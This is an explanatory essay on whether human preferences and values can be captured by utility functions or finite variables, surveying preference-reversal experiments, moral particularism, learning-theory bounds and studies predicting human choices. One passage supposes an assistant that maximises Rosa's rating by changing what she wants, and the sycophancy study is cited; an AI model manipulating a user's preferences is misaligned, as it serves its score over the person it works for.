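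When the functions disagree, the set doesn't determine what Rosa will do. She has to live somewhere, and someone who sees only where she lives can't tell whether she preferred it. Suppose she turns down the discounted offer and stays where she is, then later accepts the same flat at full rent. Neither step goes against her preferences, but she ends up paying £10 more than she needed to. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an offer she has already turned down. A model of her choices would then need to include the offers she remembers.

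In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a higher-stakes example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedoms. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete, and they conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what people prefer.

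Chang thinks even incomplete rankings leave out a fourth relation, being "on a par", and that the two careers can still be comparable because they stand in it. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to the terrible Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If no small step can make comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". If Chang is right, a set of utility functions can't distinguish options that are on a par from options that can't be compared at all.

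### Preferences that depend on the question

Procedure invariance is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking about preferences give the same order. Slovic explains it with the example of weighing two objects, where we find the same one heavier whether we compare them on a pan balance or weigh each on a scale. If this assumption fails, there is no single order for a utility function to represent.

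Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the assumption with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the "P bet" had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for.

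The students chose the two kinds of bet about equally often. But when they chose the P bet, they put a higher price on the $ bet 83% of the time. The opposite reversal happened after only 6% of $ bet choices. The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, so they were not close to indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found that random slips couldn't explain the results.

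That experiment involved no actual gambling. In another, 14 students were given long instructions on why honest prices were in their interest, then played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. When they chose the P bet, they still put a higher price on the $ bet 56% of the time. In a separate group of students, who named the most they would pay for a bet, the figure was 51%, but reversals in the opposite direction rose to 27%.

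After the roulette experiment, the experimenter tried to talk 11 of the students out of their inconsistency. If necessary, he explained how he could exploit it. He could sell a student the $ bet at the student's own price, swap it for the P bet the student preferred, and buy that back at the lower price the student had set for it. The student would then have less money and no bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Six students changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing this explanation. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

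The economists Grether and Plott then ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics" (*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, 1979). According to Slovic, they began with 13 possible reasons why economists could ignore the result, including that participants might behave oddly around psychologists. They let participants say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in income. In their first experiment, 44 students who received a fixed fee reversed after 56% of their choices of the P bet. Another 46 students, whose pay depended on their answers, reversed after 70%.

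Reversals could mean that people's preferences are circular, as with the coach seats, or that people answer the two questions differently. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by adding a cash option between a person's two prices. Suppose someone chooses the P bet but prices it at $4 and the $ bet at $7. If they would rather have the $ bet than $5, and $5 than the P bet, their preferences are circular. If they would rather have $5 than the $ bet, they have priced the $ bet too high. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. The rest were failures of procedure invariance, mostly caused by overpricing the $ bet.

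Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price an attractive bet start with the amount they could win and then lower it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. Suppose someone makes 70% of the necessary reduction. The P bet above is worth $3.95 on average, so the price should come down by 5 cents from $4, and the shortfall hardly matters. The $ bet is worth $3.94, so its price should come down by $12.06 from $16. Someone who makes 70% of that reduction will ask for about $7.56, which is $3.62 too much. In the first experiment, students overpriced the $ bets by $3.56 on average. A model can account for this with one more variable for whether the person is choosing or setting a price.

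Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer questions about them, particularly when the options are complex, important or unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In one experiment he describes, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. Preferences constructed this way may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

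Reversals are not inevitable. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015), however, credit one of those teams, Cox and Grether, only with making reversals less common. It isn't clear whether people in such markets discover preferences they already had or learn to be consistent.

Even if a model predicts both answers, we still have to decide which one to act on. Slovic doesn't treat choices as more genuine than prices. With Gregory and Lichtenstein, he proposed that people who run surveys on the value of the environment should openly help respondents build a defensible answer by taking them through each consideration. The answer then depends on the survey's design, so respondents need good reason to trust that design.

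### Preferences that depend on surroundings

A person's surroundings can affect their preferences for longer than questions can. The participant in Steiner's thread who said that preferences aren't entirely in people's heads concluded that we can't move a person to a new environment and keep their preferences the same unless we move the old environment too.

This seems too strong if it means that every preference changes with every move. Rosa will probably still like coffee in Copenhagen. Behaviour can also change without any change in preferences. If she moves somewhere wetter and takes the bus more often, she may care about staying dry as much as before. But if she learns to enjoy riding in the rain from a year among keen cyclists, her preferences have changed.

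*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that preferences change over very different timescales. Hunger affects how patient people are, a difficult choice can make people value the option they chose more highly, and older people tend to give more weight to close relationships. Economists and psychologists can represent some of these changes with state-dependent utility, in which an option's utility also depends on the person's condition when they evaluate it. A modeller can add surroundings in the same way, by writing U(option, surroundings) instead of U(option). To predict what Rosa will want in new surroundings, the model still needs data from those surroundings or similar ones.

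Even perfect predictions might not tell Rosa's assistant whether to recommend the move. Suppose she now rates life at home at 5 and life in Copenhagen at 4, but after a year in Copenhagen she would rate home at 3 and Copenhagen at 7. Her present preferences favour staying, but the ones she would acquire favour moving. The assistant knows both sets of ratings and still has no reason to use one rather than the other. If it tries to maximise her rating, it may change what she wants instead of helping her get it. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI alignment should therefore deal with how AI systems change people's preferences and check, among other things, whether people endorse the changes on reflection. But Rosa might reach different conclusions on reflection before and after the move.

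### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating even complete and stable preferences as basic. A preference only ranks two options. It can mean that someone tends to choose one option, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered, but none of these senses includes the person's reasons. Suppose Rosa prefers the bicycle to the bus, and the city opens a tram line. She won't be tempted by the tram if she cycles for the exercise, but she might be tempted by a half-empty one if she cycles to avoid crowds. She ranks the bicycle above the bus in both cases, so the assistant can't infer from that ranking what she will think of the tram.

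One proposal models decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as health or helpfulness. They then weigh these evaluations against each other as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they decide what to do. People don't have to go through all three stages every time, because they can act out of habit instead.

Someone could object that this is still a utility function with better variables, because if a program can work out how helpful an action is, its result can be used like any other number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a lot to recommend this approach, but they don't think it is enough. Such a utility function still assumes people can always trade one value off against another, and it doesn't record why they made a particular trade-off. They also warn against treating helpfulness as a simple feature, because judging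 whether an action helped someone requires working out what that person was trying to do.

They make a similar point about reward functions, which score each step separately. If Rosa has promised to meet a friend on Thursday's bus, the value of taking it depends on something she said days earlier. A reward function can take this into account only if the description of Thursday morning includes the promise. Adding that missing variable solves the problem, but adding variables can't rank two options that Rosa herself doesn't rank.

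Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still recommend modelling preferences, but with alternatives to a single utility function. These include rewards with a separate number for each value, and conditional preference networks, which can record that Rosa prefers the bus if it rains and the bicycle if it doesn't, other things being equal. They accept that every representation involves compromises. A list of comparisons between all possible futures could express any preferences, but it would be impossibly long and of little use for a choice that wasn't on it.

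They conclude that AI systems should learn a reward function only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They think a general assistant should instead try to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. When Rosa has no preference between the two flats, such an assistant could explain what she would gain and lose by moving, and leave the decision to her. It would still have to learn a lot about what she wants, or it wouldn't know which gains and losses to mention.

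## Whether a finite list of variables can be enough

A set of variables that is sufficient for one purpose, so that knowing more would make no difference, may not be sufficient for another. Suppose that only rain and tiredness affect how Rosa feels about her commute, in this way:

| Morning | Utility of cycling minus utility of the bus |
|---|---|
| Dry, rested | +3 |
| Dry, tired | +1 |
| Wet, rested | −1 |
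| Wet, tired | −3 |

If the assistant only has to decide whether to reserve a seat, it only needs to know whether it is raining. Rosa prefers to cycle on every dry morning and to take the bus on every wet one, however she slept, so a model that uses only rain predicts all her choices perfectly. Then the city starts paying people to cycle, and the payment is worth 2 units to her. On a wet morning she now prefers to cycle if she is rested (−1 + 2 = +1) but not if she is tired (−3 + 2 = −1), so the assistant also needs to know how she slept.

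It is easy to list everything that matters to an invented person, but some philosophers doubt that anyone could do the same for real values, such as kindness and fairness.

### What a good person knows

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that a kind person's understanding of what kindness requires can't be reduced to a set of rules. Suppose the rule is to spare people's feelings. Sometimes an act will upset one person and still be right, because somebody else has a right to it. We could add an exception for rights, but McDowell thought that however carefully people drew up their rules, they would meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because their view was "not susceptible of capture in any universal formula" to begin with.

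He also rejected the idea that a good person ranks their concerns in advance. Someone who misses a party to comfort a friend could have focused on other facts about the evening and acted on other concerns. They saw that the friend's trouble was what mattered, and McDowell thought no ranking could settle what matters in every situation. Some considerations also stop counting. When courage requires someone to stay, a courageous person doesn't weigh the danger against the reasons for staying, because the danger is no longer a reason to leave.

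McDowell used an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that people who don't follow a principle can't be judging consistently. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that this is the same procedure. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both our rule and the pupil's. McDowell thought that even in arithmetic, our confidence that most people won't do this rests on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If he is right, moral judgement can also be consistent without a formula.

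### Features that change sides

The philosopher W. D. Ross held in 1930 that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even if something else counts more. Jonathan Dancy denied that a feature has to count the same way each time. He calls this the holism of reasons, and his *Moral Particularism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples from both inside and outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest if the law interferes in private life.

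Holism rules out any model that gives each variable a fixed weight, but it allows more complicated formulas. Suppose a friend's presence on the bus normally adds 2 to the bus's value for Rosa, but subtracts 2 if they have just quarrelled. A formula can add 2 when the friend is there and subtract 4 when the friend is there and they have quarrelled. It needs one extra variable, for the quarrel, and one interaction between variables to represent a feature that sometimes counts in favour of an option and sometimes against it.

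The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes this as a standard reply to Dancy, and notes that Kant arguably held a theory of this form, in which someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the moral law permits it. Dancy answered that under holism any true principles would be "cosmic accidents". An accidental regularity is useful to a learner while it lasts, but the learner has no reason to expect it to continue in new kinds of situation.

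Richard Holton's version of particularism gives a reason to doubt that a finite list can be complete. He thinks that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. On his account, "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, "and that's it", then it is wrong. "That's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in the case at hand. The formula for Rosa's friend needs the same condition, since she may also avoid a friend who has flu. The assistant can add flu to its list, but it can't tell from the list whether something else is missing.

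### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They describe someone who judges an act wrong on learning that it broke a promise, then right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. Each new descriptive fact changes the judgement in a way that most people can follow.

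Their main argument starts from the fact that people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. If wrong acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, the examples would not help anyone judge new cases. So there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

The pattern can be a set of overlapping features rather than one feature that every case shares. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains this with Wittgenstein's example of games. Suppose one game shares feature F1 with a second, which shares F2 with a third, which shares F3 with a fourth. No feature belongs to all four, but each has F1, F2 or F3. The rule "has F1, F2 or F3" is more informative than a list of the four games because we can also use it to classify a fifth.

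One particularist answer, which Tsu cites in defence of the view, is Jay Garfield's argument that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear. If there were such a pattern, somebody should have written it down by now, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". But people often learn patterns they can't state. Native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to give the rule, which may be long.

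McDowell answers that a hidden formula would not make learning easier to explain. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and talks a little about why. The pupil's ability to then deal with new cases is remarkable, but guessing a universal formula from so little would be at least as remarkable. McDowell thought teaching works because pupils already share human nature and a way of life with their teachers, so a few examples are enough to refine their sense of which situations are alike.

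Dancy argued in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that people can learn moral concepts from instances even if the instances aren't similar in the way his opponents require. In the encyclopedia he compares moral knowledge with knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Dancy thinks these uses need no common core, and that knowing a range of them helps competent speakers understand new ones.

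The comparison seems to support a different conclusion, because language models have learned to use "and" in all these ways. Training adjusts a finite set of numbers to fit examples, without anyone writing down a rule. The trained network is a finite rule, although not one that a person could read and apply. Dancy suggested that neural networks could show how people classify cases without principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Marcello Guarini used small networks that classify moral cases to raise doubts about this suggestion.

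Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited. The particularists are probably right that there is no surveyable code of human values, since many people have tried to write one and others keep finding counterexamples. It is much harder to believe that there is no pattern at all, given how well people learn to apply moral words to new cases. Uri Leibowitz's *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) defends a more modest particularism, in which moral wisdom is a skill that works across many situations but can fail in completely new ones. A learned model could have the same limitation.

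Both sides also generally accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. This guarantees a function from non-moral facts to moral verdicts, but they agree that such a function isn't a moral principle, partly because it may be an enormous list that explains nothing. A value learner doesn't need its function to explain anything, but it can only learn a function that is much shorter than a list of every possible situation.

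### How long the description is

Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea of length precise. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A program of a few lines can print "01" half a million times, so that string of a million digits has low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the results themselves. Switching from one programming language to another changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data.

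Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he has a machine that can make any outcome he specifies come true. He asks it to get her far from the centre of the building. The building explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the request. He could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and ruling that out would still leave other bad outcomes possible. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains everything the man would use to judge the outcome.

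"Maximise happiness", which a utilitarian might offer as a very short description of what matters, is short only for a reader who already knows what happiness is. A programmer would have to specify which physical states count as happy, and whose happiness counts. Even that specification would describe human values only if people cared about nothing but happiness. Yudkowsky thinks they care about many things, because people evolved many separate drives instead of a single goal.

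Nobody can prove in general how complex human values are, since no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of arbitrary data. A short description that worked would refute Yudkowsky's claim, but every one so far has failed, which is evidence for it. Even if he is right, a long description can still be finite, and a learner doesn't need anyone to write it out. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay saying he hadn't meant that a superintelligent machine would struggle to understand or predict human values.

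In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a theorem that connects the length of a description with the number of examples needed to learn it. Suppose one of the rules that *n* bits can describe fits Rosa exactly. There are at most 2^*n* such rules. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^*m* of agreeing with *m* randomly chosen examples. Adding up these chances over all the bad rules shows that a learner which finds any rule that fits all the examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have one that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, provided that

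*m* ≥ (*n* × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The number of examples therefore grows with the length of the description, not with the number of possible situations. A regular Rosa with 30 yes-or-no features needs 31 numbers, or 248 bits at 8 bits each. About 3,530 examples are enough to be 99% sure of learning a rule that is wrong on at most 5% of mornings. That is nearly ten years of commuting, but far fewer than the billion mornings in a complete table. This figure covers the worst case, and learners often need fewer examples.

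A rule of a million bits would need about 14 million examples for the same guarantee. Rosa won't have that many mornings in her life, but a company with many users could collect that many examples. An assistant could learn from other people what most commuters have in common and use Rosa's own choices only for what is particular to her. This fits McDowell's account of teaching, since a few examples can be enough for a pupil who already has most of the background they need. A machine can get a lot of that background from human writing.

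The theorem doesn't cover how long it takes to find a rule that fits. It also assumes the learner will face the same mix of situations as in the examples, so it gives no guarantee about a new city.

### How many bits an error costs

Kolmogorov complexity measures an exact description, but an approximate one may be good enough. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest number of bits that can describe a quantity to within a given average error. If the quantity follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², and we can tolerate an average squared error of D, which is no larger than σ², then

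bits = ½ × log₂(σ² / D)

Suppose the amount commuters would pay to save a minute follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 pence and a standard deviation of 16 pence. An assistant with no information about Rosa should guess 40 pence, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error, D) is 16 pence. One bit about her can reduce this to 8 pence, two bits to 4 pence and four bits to 1 penny. Each halving takes one more bit, because halving the typical error divides D by four, and half the base-2 logarithm of four is one.

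The formula gives the average number of bits per quantity when one code describes many quantities together. If the assistant uses one bit for this quantity alone, to record whether Rosa is above or below the average, its typical error is about 9.6 pence.

Greater precision therefore takes few extra bits, since ten more make an error about a thousand times smaller. Describing many different things takes more, because each independent quantity needs its own bits. For example, someone could know the value Rosa places on travel time to a hundredth of a penny and still not know how much she minds the rain.

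How to divide the bits depends on which errors do the most harm. Suppose the amount people would pay to avoid a minute in the rain also varies with a standard deviation of 16 pence, independently of how they value time, and the assistant has four bits to describe both quantities for Rosa. For advice about moving house, a given squared error about time does 16 times as much harm as the same squared error about rain. The best division uses three bits for time and one for rain, which gives typical errors of 2 and 8 pence. The total harm is 16 × 4 + 64 = 128. With two bits for each, it would be 272. If the assistant wrongly assumed that errors about rain did 16 times as much harm as errors about time, it would use one bit for time and three for rain, and the harm would be 1,028.

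Even squared error involves a judgement about harm, because it treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. An assistant that orders Rosa's lunch needs only one bit to record whether she has a nut allergy, but missing a real allergy could kill her, while recording one she doesn't have would only keep nuts out of her lunch.

The number 16 in the example depends on how much Rosa would mind the results of each error, which is part of what the assistant is trying to learn. So its designers can't work out exactly how much detail it needs before they know something about her values. They can start with a rough guess and let the assistant correct it as it learns. But with only two bits, the best division for the same 16-to-1 ratio gives both to time and none to rain. If the guessed ratio is wrong, an assistant that keeps no information about how Rosa feels about rain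 will have difficulty finding out. Before it leaves rain out, it could ask her whether she minds getting wet.

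## How well a few variables predict human choices

An assistant that predicts 80% of Rosa's trips correctly may have a lot left to learn about her or almost nothing. The trips it gets wrong may depend on variables it lacks, in which case a better model could come close to 100%. Or Rosa may choose differently on mornings that match in everything a model could record, in which case part of the remaining 20% is unpredictable. We can tell these cases apart with the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach, which researchers estimate by asking people the same question more than once.

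### What repeated questions measure

Suppose that each time Rosa answers a certain yes-or-no question, she says yes with probability 0.9. The best prediction is always yes, and it is right 90% of the time. If she answers twice, her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. So the rate at which people agree with themselves is usually lower than the highest accuracy a prediction of their answers can reach.

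The agreement rate doesn't determine the ceiling exactly. Rosa would also agree with herself 82% of the time if she had firm answers to 64% of the questions and in effect tossed a coin for the other 36%. The best model would then be right only 82% of the time (64% plus half of 36%). For yes-or-no questions, an agreement rate of 82% therefore puts the ceiling between 82% and 90%. Asking each question many times narrows the range, because it shows which questions she wavers on.

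These calculations assume that she makes a fresh choice each time. The estimated ceiling will be too high if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, and too low if she permanently changes her mind between the two occasions, since a model that accounted for the change could predict both answers. Repeating a question word for word also doesn't show how her answers change when it is reworded, as in the preference reversals between choosing and pricing.

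The ceiling on a model's accuracy also depends on which variables it includes. If Rosa's answers vary with how she slept, a model that includes sleep can exceed the ceiling for models that omit it. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone usually has a lower ceiling than a separate model of each person, because it can't account for differences between people.

### Prices for gambles

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compared economic theories with the best predictions that anyone could make from the same variables. (The later journal version is called *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*.) Their measure is

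completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. This method works when there are few situations and many answers to each, so it would not work for Rosa's billion kinds of morning. In one experiment, 179 students in Zurich considered 50 gambles, each with two possible outcomes, and named the smallest sure payment they would take instead of playing each gamble. For every gamble, the table predicts the average payment named in one part of the data, and the researchers check that prediction against the rest.

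The naive model values a gamble at its average payoff. Expected utility theory replaces amounts of money with utilities, using one adjustable number. Cumulative prospect theory also replaces the probabilities with weights, and has four adjustable numbers.

| Prediction rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
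| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Both theories use the same three variables: the two outcomes and the probability of the first. The improvement from 11% to 95% therefore came from a better formula. With the parameter values that best fit these students' choices, a 5% chance counts as about 10%, and a 95% chance as only about 70%.

The theory is 95% complete, but its squared error in predicting individual students' prices is still 65% as large as that of the naive guess. Students price the same gamble differently, and the theory predicts the same price for everyone. When a theory is nearly complete, a better formula using the same variables can hardly improve its predictions. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that substantially better predictions would need more variables, such as how a person priced other gambles.

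Completeness also depends on which questions the experimenters ask. The same researchers studied people's first moves in games where each player has three options. The theory they tested allows for players who think more or less deeply about each other, but in these games it simply predicted that people would choose the option with the highest average payoff against an opponent who picks at random. This prediction was 68% complete for one set of 359 games and 97% complete for 175 games in which one option had a far higher average payoff than the others. In another task, people tried to write down sequences that looked like coin tosses, and the best theory was only 24% complete.

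A theory may also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost any answers, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports completeness together with restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains restrictiveness as a test of how well a theory can fit invented data. If a theory fits invented prices as closely as real ones, we learn little about people from its fit to the real ones.

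The scores above also set each theory's adjustable numbers to whatever values fit the data best, which no one can do before seeing the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a second score, probabilistic completeness, which takes account of all the predictions a theory makes as those numbers vary, and of the probability it gives each one. A theory that gives high probability to values that fit badly gets a lower score, even if its best version fits very well.

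Fifty gambles are also a small sample of the gambles people could face. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, reported in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They trained neural networks on the results, constraining each network so that it could be read as a psychological theory. This reproduced several historical discoveries and showed that existing theories could be improved. The more accurate models allowed the value of a gamble to depend on the gamble it was paired with. The Zurich data could not have shown this, because the students priced one gamble at a time.

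### Judgements of AI answers

Companies train AI systems partly on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict these choices, but it doesn't show why people prefer one answer. To find out, researchers can look for features that people can understand and that also predict the choices. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 24 such features, chosen in advance with the help of a language model, to analyse 15,000 comparisons.

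Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had a program find the features instead. They studied seven collections of comparisons, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. For each collection, they trained a small neural network to summarise the difference between two answers using 32 numbers, only about four of which were used for any one pair. A language model then described what each number measured, for example whether an answer "uses emojis".

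They used these features to predict which answer people had chosen, and measured the result by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which the first answer won than to a random case in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The readable features reached 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, which is about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six collections.

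The two-thirds figure is a share of what one reward model could predict, which may be well below the noise ceiling. A stronger predictor would make the share smaller, but we can't tell how much smaller without repeated judgements. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the cognitive and social properties of such judgements "strikingly under-examined" in *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute.

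Adding facts about the person has helped less than one might expect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model that weighted the features of an answer the same way for everyone scored 65.6% in predicting which answers people chose. Letting the weights vary with people's demographics, stated priorities or reasons lowered the score by a third of a percentage point or less in each case. Each added variable means more numbers to estimate, and errors in those estimates can cancel out the benefit, so this result doesn't show that people want the same things. What people had rewarded in other conversations predicted their choices better than the priorities they set on sliders, by about a third of a percentage point.

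### New tasks

A model that predicts choices well in one setting may have learned preferences specific to that setting. *What's In My Human Feedback?* found that on LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. In a dataset that Anthropic made to train helpful and harmless assistants, people preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. The paper also found that jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in the Anthropic dataset, so a model that learned the effect of jokes from one would predict the wrong direction in the other.

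Simple theories sometimes predict better than flexible methods when the setting changes. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), machine-learning methods predicted the prices people put on gambles better than economic theories did when the training and test data came from the same source, but worse when the test data came from a new source.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead trained one very large model, the language model Llama, to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments written out as text. The data included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They called the trained model Centaur and tested it on participants whose data they had kept out of the training.

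The researchers scored each model by the probability it had given to the option the person then chose. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the typical probability was 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama before the extra training, and 57% for specialised models from psychology, most of which use a few variables suited to one kind of task. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment, so those models had missed regularities that a larger model could learn.

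The difference was greater when the task changed. Centaur had been trained on tasks with two options and some with more than three, but none with exactly three. In a new task with three options, it gave the option people actually chose a typical probability of 66%. The specialised model gave it 38%, hardly better than the 33% from guessing. When only the story around a familiar task changed, from spaceships to magic carpets, the figures were 60% for Centaur and 54% for the specialised model.

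Centaur was given each person's earlier choices in the experiment, which made its task easier than predicting a stranger's choices from nothing. Binz and colleagues therefore also had it generate whole runs of choices by itself. In one two-option task it earned an average reward of 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. Critics have found larger differences. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts well, but report that the behaviour it generates departs systematically from human behaviour. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Such differences matter a good deal to someone who wants to use Centaur in place of people in a new experiment, though they may not matter to someone who only wants to predict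 a person's next choice.

### Particular people

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to model whole individuals in a study now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person. The first version of the study reported that the model matched about 69% of people's answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The study became known for the ratio of the first figure to the second, 85%. For models given only a person's demographics, the ratio was 71%.

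That scale makes the models look closer to the ceiling than they are, because it divides by people's agreement with themselves, which is usually below the ceiling, as in the yes-or-no example. It also gives the models credit for answers that are easy to predict. If predicting the most common answer to every question were right 55% of the time, the model would have gained 14 of the 26 points between that guess and people's agreement with themselves, or 54%.

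Researchers now call such a model of an individual a digital twin, and many have tested twins on new questions. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared twins in 19 studies with the people they were meant to imitate. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from each other, but did little to help predict a particular person's exact answer.

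This result is compatible with high accuracy on a survey. If 80% of people say yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone is right 80% of the time but makes the same prediction for any two people. An assistant that serves one person needs to predict where that person differs from the rest.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares digital twins given only a person's demographics with twins also given some of that person's survey answers, in a study of attitudes to retirement. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses a personality questionnaire to check whether twins' answers are accurate and whether they relate to each other in the way people's answers do. A twin could get most answers right and still fail the second check, for instance by describing a person as shy in one answer and as the centre of every party in another.

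### Who should get the kidney

People in these experiments rarely answered the same question more than twice, but researchers studying moral choices about kidney transplants have repeated questions far more often. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in five features, such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of the two studies, 52 people answered 60 questions a session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered.

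For each repeated question, the researchers counted how often a person gave their own more frequent answer. This estimates the noise ceiling for a model of that person on that question. The estimate is slightly too high, because random variation alone usually makes one answer more frequent. In ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, the more frequent side comes up about 62% of the time on average. The figure was at least 99% for the three questions on which almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six questions consistently.

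Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the controversial questions, they took longer when they went against their usual choice. On one of these questions, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The researchers also fitted each person's choices with the Boltzmann rule, using a weighted sum of the patients' features as the utility. As the rule predicts, people were less consistent when the two patients had similar utilities.

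A few features were enough to predict most of these choices. In this study, separate models for each person, using only the patients' features, had an average accuracy of 89%. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and four features, the average was 91%.

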